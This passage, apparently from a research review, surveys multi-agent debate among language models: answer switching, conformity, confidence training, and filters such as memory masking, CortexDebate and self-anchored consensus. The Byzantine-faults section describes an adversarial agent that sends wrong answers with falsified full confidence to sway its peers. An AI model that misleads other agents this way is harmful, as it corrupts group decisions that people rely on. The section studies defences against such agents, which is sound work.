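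Agents were still more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose original answers had equal support among their peers. After reading the others' reasoning, wrong agents with at least one right peer adopted the right answer 40.4 percent of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 32.1 percent of the time. The gap was about as large when agents saw only the others' answers (33.1 versus 24.4 percent). This suggests that agents favored right answers mostly because they checked them against the question, and that their peers' arguments helped little.

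Another 487 cases support this. In these, agents kept their answer when they reconsidered alone and when they saw only the others' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once they saw the reasoning. The switches corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, with 146 going from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning moves an agent more than the peer's answer alone, so agents don't literally count answers. The balance between the two varied between models. In another test, they forced agents to answer immediately after reading the other responses. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4 percent already gave the new one then, compared with 22.3 percent when agents had reread only their own response. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5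 and 12.6 percent for Gemma-4-E4B.

Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers therefore justifies a choice they have already made, so an agent's explanation of why it changed its answer is weak evidence of the actual cause. The choice can still be a good one, because a model can process an argument while reading it.

### From right to wrong and from wrong to right

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) defines two rates that a single count of changed answers mixes together. The harmful rate, h, is the share of initially right agents that end up wrong. The corrective rate, c, is the share of initially wrong agents that end up right. If a fraction p of agents start out right, average accuracy rises only when

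```
(1 − p) · c  >  p · h
```

At a starting accuracy of 80 percent, debate raises accuracy only if wrong agents correct themselves at more than four times the rate at which right agents switch to a wrong answer. At 30 percent, accuracy rises even if wrong agents correct themselves at half the rate at which right agents switch. Debate could therefore raise the same agents' accuracy on a hard benchmark and lower it on an easy one.

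*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* counted how agents' answers changed over two rounds of debate in groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. More agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across ten groups and three benchmarks, debate left the group less accurate than a vote on its first answers in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, but rose 5.6 points for a group with one agent of each kind. The accuracy of three GPT-4o-mini agents barely changed on any benchmark.

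Agents that had the right answer were most likely to switch to a wrong one when neither of the other agents agreed with them. Conformity could explain this, but so could reasonable doubt, since an agent has most reason to doubt its answer when no other agent shares it. A prompt that promised a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them. If agents had been giving up answers they knew to be right just to be agreeable, the prompt should have reduced these switches. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was right.

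### Influence without an argument

What agents are told about their relations with one another can also influence their answers, independently of what the responses contain. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* added prompt statements about how agents regard, trust or influence one another, without changing the rules of the debate. In three-round debates on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, describing relations as fully friendly usually made the final answer less accurate than using prompts without such statements. With some versions of the statements, the agents agreed more often, but the answer they agreed on was less often correct.

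Part of this effect doesn't require another agent, so "social pressure" may be the wrong name for it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer attributed to a named speaker with similar text attributed to nobody. One unattributed wrong answer changed the model's answer in 91.6 percent of cases, compared with 51.3 percent for one from a named speaker. The models also tended to assign their new wrong answers probabilities close to 1, so a rule that passes on only confident responses could still pass on these errors.

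Information about an answer's source can be useful. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record affected agents more than its professional credentials did, which is sensible if the record is accurate. But agreement after a debate is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among independent agents. In the study's three-round debates, wrong answers were unanimous 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often, depending on the model, than when agents only reread their own responses. Debate still beat a vote with equal computation by about one point in two of the three models, and the gain in the third was smaller and inconclusive.

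### Where debate does beat voting

On MATH with GPT-4o-mini, two of the frameworks that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 75.4 and 75.9 percent, against 74.0 for self-consistency. They also tried debates in which each response came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random. With Du and colleagues' method, these mixed debates averaged 76.7 percent over the nine benchmarks, against 74.3 and 69.9 for debates with one model. Different models make different mistakes, so an agent can learn more from its peers. However, the mixed debates did no better than the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, working alone and thinking step by step, which averaged 77.0 percent on the same benchmarks.

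In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested debate on error detection, in which agents check whether another model's response contains a mistake. They paired different models and had a judge give the verdict. Always choosing whichever model was right would have removed 18 to 77 percent of the stronger model's errors. Ordinary debate aimed at consensus instead scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger model often gave up correct judgements to reach agreement.

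Chen and colleagues instead told each agent to supply evidence the other had missed and to look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checked that quotations matched the source text exactly. With the same token budget, this version outperformed both self-consistency and voting. The judge read the disagreements in full, so the agents didn't have to settle them first.

Debate's defenders also point to cases in which every agent starts with a wrong answer and the group ends with the right one. Du and colleagues described such cases in their original experiments. A vote on the first answers could not have produced the right one, but a second attempt may have been enough, even without an exchange of reasoning. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents that reconsidered alone went from wrong to right 727 times. Evidence that the exchange helps would have to show that agents recover in this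 way more often with peers than without them.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

The martingale argument would no longer apply if right answers carried more weight than wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to give them more weight by having each agent add a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its response. In their version of the counting model, the reader adds a response's confidence weight to its count instead of adding 1. Suppose that right answers in the earlier example had a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4. Right answers, which make up 60 percent of the responses, would supply 75 percent of the expected weight, and average accuracy would tend to rise from round to round. The proof assumes that more confident answers are right more often and that readers respond to the scores as they do in the model.

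Language models are often just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so Zhu and colleagues trained models to satisfy both assumptions with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The confidence reward is proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the agent's confidence score rescaled to between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.9, these logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3. An agent earns the highest average confidence reward by reporting its true chance of being right. A second reward, for correct answers during the debate, trains agents to use the others' scores.

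Five agents debated over five rounds. The models had been trained on the first three benchmarks in the table but not on GPQA or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Accuracy in percent | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vote | 90.8 | 80.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 88.2 |
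| Qwen2.5-7B, trained confidence | 91.0 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 35.0 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote | 87.0 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary debate | 85.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 31.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained confidence | 88.2 | 73.4 | 72.0 | 35.2 | 88.2 |

Training removed the losses from ordinary debate and put the agents slightly ahead of the vote on familiar benchmarks, with larger gains on the two new ones. Even without training, debate beat the vote on GPQA, the hardest of the five. Zhu and colleagues also found, across 62 datasets, that debate tended to gain more on harder material, where the agents' first answers varied more and they had fewer right answers to lose.

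It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from confidence itself. A comparison model was rewarded for correct answers but not for confidence, and started its debates from a deliberately varied set of first answers. With Llama on GPQA, it scored 35.0 percent, compared with 35.2 for the equivalent model that was also trained on confidence. The difference was larger with Qwen on GSM8K, at 89.3 percent without confidence training and 93.2 with it. The results also don't include a vote among the trained agents before they debate, so they don't show how much the exchange adds after training.

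Even well-calibrated confidence scores are hard to combine once agents have read each other. If two independent agents each have an 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that this kind of calculation is overconfident after a two-agent debate, because the agents partly repeat the same evidence. Elahi et al. correct for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a factor between 0 and 1, which they fit on separate questions. A factor of one half would bring the 94 percent back down to 80, as if the second agent had added no evidence.

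## Filtering responses by confidence or rating

Under full transmission, an agent must judge which responses in its prompt are right. A filter does part of this judging beforehand by scoring every response and passing on only those that score well. The score can come from the agent that wrote the response, the agent about to read it, or the probabilities the model computed while writing it.

### Memory masking step by step

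*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* adds one step between the rounds of an ordinary debate. The "memories" of the title are the responses from the previous round. The step has three parts:

1. The agents' own model, acting as a rater, reads the question and the responses. It labels a response YES if it is completely correct, NO if any part is incorrect, and NOT SURE otherwise.
2. A script turns the labels into a mask, with a 1 for every YES and a 0 for every NO. Under the loose rule a NOT SURE counts as a YES, and under the strict rule it counts as a NO.
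3. The next prompt contains the question and every response with a 1, word for word, and the agents answer again.

All the agents can share one set of labels because they are copies of one model. The filter also applies to an agent's own last response, so the agent may no longer see it. If every response gets a NO, the agents see only the question, as they did in round 1. In the gem problem, a rater that did the subtraction correctly would keep agent 2's response and mask the other two.

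A second version replaces the rater with perplexity. For a response of L tokens, where P(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading everything before it, the formula is

```
perplexity  =  exp( −(1/L) · [ log P(token 1) + ... + log P(token L) ] )
```

A response whose tokens all had a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. The script keeps only the response with the lowest perplexity. This takes no extra model call, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But perplexity measures how predictable the text was to the model, and a familiar mistake can be as predictable as a correct solution. In round 2, all three agents read the same response, so the round amounts to three attempts to check one solution.

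### The argument for removing wrong responses

The paper supports its filter with a small probability model. An agent working alone is right with probability p. After reading n wrong responses, it is right with probability e^(−αn), where a larger α means wrong responses mislead it more easily.

If three agents have p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, an agent that reads no wrong responses is certain to be right. Its chance of being right falls to 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22 after it reads one, two and three wrong responses, respectively. If each of three agents is right with probability a, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability 3a² − 2a³.

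| Wrong responses in round 1 | Probability | One agent in round 2 | Vote after round 2, everything sent | Vote after round 2, one wrong response removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.216 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

A plain vote after round 1 would be right with probability 0.65. Sending every response therefore makes the group slightly less accurate than not debating, while removing one wrong response, whenever there is one, makes it much more accurate.

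The paper concludes that extra agents help only when each agent is right more often than wrong, whereas removing wrong responses always helps. It also concludes that debate without a filter can at best match self-consistency, but this doesn't follow from the model. The proof compares upper and lower limits on the two probabilities, and a lower limit on one of them doesn't determine which is larger. In the example, debate with full transmission beats the three-way vote when α is below about 0.43.

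### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends only on n, the number of wrong responses an agent reads. An agent that reads three right responses and an agent that reads nothing both have n = 0, so the formula predicts that both will be right with certainty. Taken literally, it implies that the best transmission rule is to send nothing. But if the filter removes all of an agent's inputs, the agent has only the question to go on, as it did at the start, and is right with probability 0.6.

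The formula also leaves out right responses, so under it removing one has no effect and no filter can do harm. The figure of 0.86 assumes that the rater always picks out a wrong response when there is one to remove, so it is better read as an upper limit for a perfect rater than as a forecast.

If the formula's exponential shape is right, each additional wrong response should multiply an agent's chance of being right by the same factor. In the experiment of Hao and colleagues, where each GPT-4o agent had four peers, the factor varied. Agents were right 89.2, 61.2, 14.0 and 5.6 percent of the time with one, two, three and four wrong peers, which gives factors of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.40. The steepest fall came when wrong peers went from half of the group to a majority, so removing one wrong response probably matters most when it breaks a wrong majority.

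### Results of memory masking

The experiments used three agents and two rounds, so the filter ran once per question. The scores in the table are averages over five runs of 100 questions each. The vote is among six independent responses.

| Accuracy in percent | Vote of six | Debate, everything sent | Self-rating, loose | Self-rating, strict | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
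| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.4 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 82.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 44.4 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 82.2 |

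The perplexity filter's largest gain is 9 points, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. A single agent scored 77.8 percent there without debate, and the vote scored 82.0, so most of the gain recovered accuracy that debate had lost. Strict self-rating recovered slightly more, while loose self-rating left the score unchanged. The two rules differ only in how they treat NOT SURE responses, so the benefit here came from removing solutions that the rater couldn't judge.

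Filtering lowered accuracy in other cases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 79.2 to 75.0 percent on MATH when its agents read only the response with the lowest perplexity, a drop of about two standard errors. The script cut its long responses to the first 4,096 tokens, so the one solution agents read may have broken off before its answer. Both filters also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, and the strict rule lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by five points.

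The AIME results are too coarse to support any conclusion. The perplexity filter raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from two right answers out of 30 to four on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from four to two on the 2024 exam. It changed QwQ-32B's 2024 score by one question. The scores are all whole numbers of questions, with no spread reported, so they look like single runs.

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* concludes that weaker models should use self-rating and stronger ones perplexity. The MATH results don't fit that advice. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with strict self-rating than with perplexity, and QwQ-32B scored 79.6 percent with self-rating and 75.0 percent with perplexity. (The next section covers a later retest of the perplexity rule.) Part of a further comparison, with six agents, is hard to believe. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reported to score 66 to 67 percent on MMLU-Pro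 in the filtered debates, although three agents had reached only 35 to 37 percent and a vote among six reached 41 percent.

Debate also beat self-consistency in cases where the theory rules this out. With Qwen2.5-7B, debate with full transmission led the vote of six by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, 8.2 points on GSM8K and one question on AIME 2024. Formatting may explain part of the GSM8K lead, a possibility that Choi and colleagues' results had already raised. A single agent scored only 64.8 percent on GSM8K. Agents had to put their answers between fixed tags, and reading well-formed examples from the others may have helped them comply.

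Self-rating used 13 to 66 percent more tokens than ordinary debate, because the rater has to read every response before the agents do. The perplexity filter used about a third fewer tokens than ordinary debate in most cases. With three agents and 650-token responses, the agents read 5,850 tokens in round 2 of an ordinary debate. A single rating pass adds 1,950 tokens. If each agent reads only one response, the total the agents read falls to 1,950. The vote of six usually used even fewer tokens than the perplexity filter, around half as many as debate. For the two mathematics models, it was also more accurate than any of the filtered debates on all three benchmarks in the table.

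### CortexDebate: weighting each link between agents

Memory masking gives every agent the same selection. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, instead choose separately for each reader. Before every exchange, a program computes a weight for the link from agent *i*, the source, to agent *j*, the reader:

```
W(i→j)  =  C · R · I / S
```

The formula comes from a management consultancy's account of trust between people, and the four factors have these meanings:

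- C, credibility, is the inverse of the training loss that a published scaling law predicts from the source's number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on.
- R, reliability, is the source's average confidence in its own answers so far.
- I, intimacy, is 1 minus the average similarity between the two agents' responses, so that it is high when they differ.
- S, self-orientation, is the number of exchanges with other agents that the source has missed.

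For each reader, the program averages the weights of all incoming links and cuts those below the average. Suppose a reader has three possible sources with equal C and S. Their confidence scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and their similarities to the reader are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The products of R and I are 0.08, 0.18 and 0.12, with an average of about 0.13, so the program keeps only the second link. It cuts the link from the most confident source because that source's response is nearly the same as the reader's own.

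As printed, the formula divides by zero for any agent that has missed nothing, which includes every agent in the first exchange. The factor C hardly distinguishes between the models in the experiment, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the same amount of training text, going from 7 to 9 billion changes C by less than one percent.

The five agents, each a different model, debated for up to five rounds on 100 questions from each of eight benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, CortexDebate scored 59.3 percent, compared with 47.3 for Du and colleagues' method and 46.0 for a vote. It also shortened the agents' input by as much as 71 percent. Sun and colleagues then took the method apart, with these averages over all eight benchmarks:

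| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 60.5 |
| Sparse links | 62.7 |
| Sparse links, sources rate themselves | 62.1 |
| Sparse links, peers rate the sources | 66.7 |
| Sparse links, formula without I and S | 66.7 |
| Sparse links, complete formula | 69.4 |

Choosing sources by their confidence in themselves was no better than using sparse links alone, whereas ratings by peers added four points. The fifth row scores 4.6 points higher than the third, which is puzzling because the two should behave much alike. Without I and S, the formula consists of C, which barely varies, and the sources' average confidence in themselves. Averaging confidence over several rounds may help, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

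Sun and colleagues describe the resulting debates as equal as well as sparse, because overconfident agents no longer dominate. Their figures on MATH don't quite support the claim of equality. Under full transmission, every agent took part in 13.6 exchanges per question. Under CortexDebate, the Qwen and Llama agents took part in 11.5 and 11.4, but Mistral and Gemma in only 6.2 and 5.5. Factor S contributes to this gap because it raises the weight of agents that have participated frequently, which makes them more likely to participate again. All five agents were still four to seven points more accurate than under full transmission.

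### Self-anchored consensus: the reader rates what it receives

If an agent's influence depends on the confidence it reports, a faulty or malicious agent can gain influence by always reporting 100 percent. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, remove this weakness by ignoring what senders report. (A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member of a network may send anything at all, including deliberate falsehoods.) In their method, self-anchored consensus, each exchange has four steps:

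1. Every agent sends its response to the agents it is connected to.
2. Every agent uses its own model to score the responses it receives from 0 to 1, and does the same for its own response.
3. It picks out the responses that score below its own and discards the lowest of them, up to a fixed number F.
4. It reads the remaining responses, with their scores, and answers again.

With F = 1, an agent that gives itself 0.7 and its peers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 discards only the last. If it gives itself 0.1, it discards nothing. Each agent makes two calls per exchange, one to score and one to answer, so a group of seven with six exchanges makes 91 calls, compared with 49 in ordinary debate.

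Lee and colleagues prove that if an agent hears from at most F unreliable peers, every response it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring response from a reliable agent. They also give conditions on the network under which every agent has at least one response left to read. The guarantee covers only scores, so it does not protect agents from wrong responses if the scorer rates those above correct ones.

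The main tests used a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, with F = 3. The adversary sent wrong responses and claimed full confidence. On 100 MATH problems with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents (GPT-4o-mini) fell from 81 to 78 percent accuracy and the weak ones (GPT-3.5-turbo) rose from 26 to 34. With open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the strong agents (Qwen3-4B) rose from 68 to 72 percent and the weak ones (Qwen2.5-1.5B) from 42 to 55. An earlier method that relies on the senders' stated confidence lost much more accuracy in both cases, with GPT-4o-mini falling from 81 to 50 percent.

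That earlier method is the only baseline, and it relies on the confidence scores that the adversary falsifies. The comparison therefore shows that senders' confidence isn't safe to use among untrustworthy agents, but not that the new filter beats ordinary debate or a vote. In one test, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on problems from HMMT, an American mathematics tournament. All four copies solved every problem before the exchange began, so a vote among the seven first answers would have been right every time. After six exchanges with the filter, the majority was right on 93.3 percent of the problems.

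Final scores can also depend on when the debate stops. Four GPT-5 agents in a fully connected group initially scored 83.3 percent on 30 everyday reasoning questions. Their score was 70.0 percent after the fifth exchange and 83.3 percent again after the sixth and last.

### Removing a response or attaching a score to it

Self-anchored consensus removes some responses and shows the agents scores for the rest. Other systems keep every response in the prompt and only attach scores. The agents can then still read a correct response that scored low, but the prompt is no shorter, and the effect of the scores depends entirely on how the agents use them.

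The idea goes back at least to *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), in which ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 gave a confidence score with every answer. For up to three exchanges, each agent read all the answers, explanations and confidence scores, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the final answer. Accuracy was 79.0 percent on 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning. With the confidence scores removed from both the prompts and the vote, accuracy was 77.7 percent, a difference within the variation between runs. Replacing the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

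Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, report larger effects. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The agents gave a first answer, then took turns in two further rounds. An agent's confidence score was either a number from 0 to 100 that it stated or the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. With Llama, the best version with scores reached 83.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 78.3 percent for the same debate without scores.

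Part of that gain comes from how the group settled disagreements. Two agents who disagree have no majority, so the version without scores chose an answer at random, while the other took the more confident agent's answer. Each agent's own accuracy in the last round isn't affected by this difference. Llama's rose from 76.7 to 83.4 percent when it could see scores, and GPT-4o-mini's from 79.8 to 81.4, so the scores did influence what the agents wrote. But Llama was already 82.0 percent accurate working alone, so seeing scores mainly kept it from abandoning right answers, as it had in the debate without them.

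Elahi and colleagues retested Lin and Hooi's system with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, in debates with a single exchange. They used MMLU and four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or a writer's stance, and measured F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On every task, debate with confidence scores came within one point of ordinary debate. Both kinds of debate scored 3 to 8 points below the best single agent on the classification tasks and about 4 points above it on MMLU. DebUnc, a 2024 method by Yoffe and colleagues that also gives agents measures of each other's uncertainty, did even worse, losing 20 points on one task. The benefit of attaching scores therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models and tasks.

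*CortexDebate* comes closest to directly comparing the removal of responses with labelling them, since it includes ReConcile as a baseline. With the same five models, ReConcile scored 53.7 percent on MMLU-Pro and CortexDebate scored 59.3 percent. ReConcile's agents agreed with each other more often than those of any other method, but their accuracy fluctuated from round to round. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overconfident agents persuading the rest. The two systems also differ in their prompts and voting methods, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to removal alone.

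### What calibration can fix

A model that states 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is badly calibrated. The usual remedy needs a set of questions with known answers. Platt scaling, which worked best for Lin and Hooi, fits two numbers A and B to such a set and replaces each raw score s with

```
calibrated score  =  1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B))
```

If A is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher calibrated score, so calibration can't change the order of responses from a group of copies that share one curve. A rule that keeps the top response, like the perplexity version of memory masking, therefore keeps the same response before and after calibration. Such a rule depends on discrimination, meaning that right responses score higher than wrong ones.

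Calibration matters when a rule compares scores with a fixed threshold or across different models. If one model gives every answer a confidence of 95 and another rarely goes above 70, the first wins almost every dispute until each model's scores are adjusted with its own calibration curve. Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct model was also the more confident one in disputes between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 where one of them was right. They measured confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens.

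| Right agent more confident, percent of disputes | First answers | After one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no calibration | 60.8 | 27.3 |
| MMLU, Platt scaling | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Platt scaling | 61.4 | 51.4 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Even with calibration, confidence picked the right agent only about two times out of three on the first answers. After one exchange it did little better than chance, and without calibration it did much worse. The second column covers fewer and probably harder disputes, since the exchange had already settled many of the others. But a filter has to handle these disputes in later rounds, so testing it only on first answers would overstate how well it works.

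CortexDebate and ReConcile both adjust stated confidence with fixed rules that use no data. In CortexDebate, scores of 0.8 or more become 0.8, and scores from 0.6 up to 0.8 become 0.6. This limits the influence of an agent that always claims certainty, but it also erases any real difference between 0.8 and 0.99.

### Where to set the threshold

A strict filter removes more wrong responses than a lenient one, but it also removes more right ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose three agents are each right with probability 0.6. Suppose also that a lenient filter keeps 90 percent of right responses and 50 percent of wrong ones, while a strict filter keeps 50 percent of right responses and 10 percent of wrong ones.

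| Percent | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the kept responses that are right | 60 | 73 | 88 |
| Chance that no right response remains | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| Chance that no response remains at all | 0 | 2 | 29 |

With the strict filter, nearly every response the agents read is right, but in a third of cases they have no right response to read. Whether the filter helps overall depends on how easily wrong responses mislead the agents and how well the agents do without help. In memory masking, the strict rule scored about 10 points higher than the loose rule for one model on MATH, but nearly 5 points lower for another on MMLU-Pro. One would expect such mixed results if models differ in both respects.

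Rules without an explicit threshold still have one built in. Keeping only the response with the lowest perplexity discards two out of three responses even when all three are right. CortexDebate's comparison with the average always cuts at least one link unless all the weights are equal. Self-anchored consensus can remove nothing, but F must be chosen in advance, without knowing how many agents will be wrong.

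Elahi and colleagues learn their thresholds from held-out questions and apply them at a different point. In their method, confidence gating, both agents read each other's reasoning and answer again, but an agent's new answer replaces its old one only if the agent's confidence has risen enough. They measure this rise in log-odds, which is log(c/(1 − c)) for a confidence of c. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent would switch if its confidence rose from 60 to 75 percent (0.69 in log-odds), but not from 60 to 70 percent (0.44). If the agents still disagree, the method uses the more confident agent's answer.

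When confidence was computed from token probabilities, gating scored within half a point of the best single agent on the three tasks where ordinary debate had lost 5 to 8 points. It gained 1.6 points on hate speech, where ordinary debate had lost 3. On MMLU, where debate helps, it kept less than half of the gain (1.9 points out of 4.4). A variant that also filters what agents read gave similar results. In this variant, if the gap in confidence is large, the more confident agent presents its reasoning and only the other agent reads it.

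### When the rater makes the same mistake

In the gem problem, agents 1 and 3 both assume 40 rubies. If the rater makes the same assumption, it labels their responses YES and agent 2's NO. The filter then removes the only correct solution and passes on two wrong ones that agree.

Memory masking can keep wrong responses because the same model writes and rates them. The model can easily catch a random slip on a second reading, but if a misconception led it to a wrong answer in round 1, it is likely to approve that answer afterwards. With Qwen2.5-7B, most of the responses that self-rating kept were correct on 90 percent of GSM8K questions, 55 percent of MATH questions and only 15 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. These percentages are a harsh measure of the filter because they also count questions that no agent answered correctly, but on the hardest material the agents still seldom received a mostly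 correct set of responses.

In self-anchored consensus, each agent chooses which responses to keep, so one bad rater doesn't mislead the whole group. But Lee and colleagues note that an agent that is overconfident and wrong still gives low scores to the right responses it receives, discards them and stays wrong, however reliable its peers are. Raters built on different models should share fewer mistakes. This fits the results of CortexDebate, where all five agents were different models and peer ratings worked better than self-ratings.

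Confidence computed from token probabilities has the same problem, because a shared misconception can make a wrong answer highly probable. Stated confidence is also unreliable over long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models as single agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. Averaging over all questions can similarly make a filter look better than it is, since the majority is right on most questions in an easy benchmark. A better test would measure how often the filter keeps the right response when most of the agents are wrong.

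## Filtering for disagreement and limiting who reads whom

A confidence filter can let through a mistake that several agents share. Other filters pass on responses that differ from each other, regardless of how correct they look. Limiting which agents read each other takes less compute, because it doesn't require examining the responses. Both methods are meant to keep one popular answer from filling every prompt.

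### Why repetition carries so much weight

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, treat each response as the expression of an underlying idea, which they call a concept. In the gem problem, one concept might be that "35 fewer rubies" means 175 − 35, and another that there are 40 rubies. An agent weighs each concept by how plausible it is and how well it fits the question. It then multiplies that weight by the probability of every response it has read:

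```
weight of a concept  =  prior · fit to the question · P(response 1 | concept) · ... · P(response n | concept)
```

Suppose an agent on its own gives the right concept a weight of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and each response is twice as probable under the concept it expresses as under the other. After one right response and two wrong ones, the weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 1.6, so the right concept's share falls to 43 percent. With one right response and five wrong ones, it falls to 9 percent. Each response here multiplies a concept's weight, whereas in the counting model of Choi and colleagues it adds to an answer's support. Multiplying would be correct if the responses were independent evidence, but copies of one model often repeat the same error.

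Estornell and Liu call the result an echo chamber. They prove that enough similar responses will determine an agent's next response, whatever the question and the other responses contain. More copies don't help if most of them share a misconception. In one example, models asked about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" correctly linked it to West Virginia, but they treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same state, and all of them gave the wrong answer.

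Their remedy starts with two filters. Quality pruning keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question, and diversity pruning keeps those furthest in meaning from each other. Both measure distance with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A model then lists the errors in each remaining response and rewrites it. With six GPT-3.5 agents over ten rounds, the three steps together raised accuracy on MMLU from 74 to 79 percent.

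Diversity pruning alone, however, scored below ordinary debate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. With Mistral 7B on MMLU, accuracy fell from 65 to 58 percent. Estornell and Liu designed the steps to work together. Their proof that diversity pruning helps assumes that at least half of the agents share a misconception. When most agents are right, the unusual responses are mostly wrong, and diversity pruning tends to keep them.

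### Diversity-aware retention

*Hear Both Sides* combines a disagreement filter with two extra pieces of information for the agents. Its method, diversity-aware retention, has four steps between rounds:

1. A script computes an uncertainty score for each response, the logarithm of its perplexity, and puts it into the next prompt beside the response.
2. The script also puts the most frequent answer from the last round into the prompt, labelled as the majority vote.
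3. A filter model reads all the responses and the vote. Its instructions are to choose the agents that differ most from each other and from the vote, and to return only their index numbers.
4. The script copies the chosen responses into the next prompt word for word. If the filter chooses none, the script copies them all.

The filter model needs no training, and nobody has to set a confidence threshold. In the paper's illustration, agents in the majority read their own response and the dissenting one, while the dissenter reads everything. In the gem problem, agents 1 and 3 would each read one solution that gives 225 and the one that gives 595, and agent 2 would read all three. Four of the seven responses in the three prompts would be wrong, compared with six of nine under full transmission. (The printed algorithm is simpler and gives every agent the same selection.)

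### How many independent responses a group has

The theoretical argument for keeping disagreement treats each response as a noisy measurement of the true answer. Every measurement has the same variance σ², and any two have the same correlation ρ. To get the variance of their average, one adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

```
variance of the average  =  σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N
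```

The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent responses:

```
N_eff  =  N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

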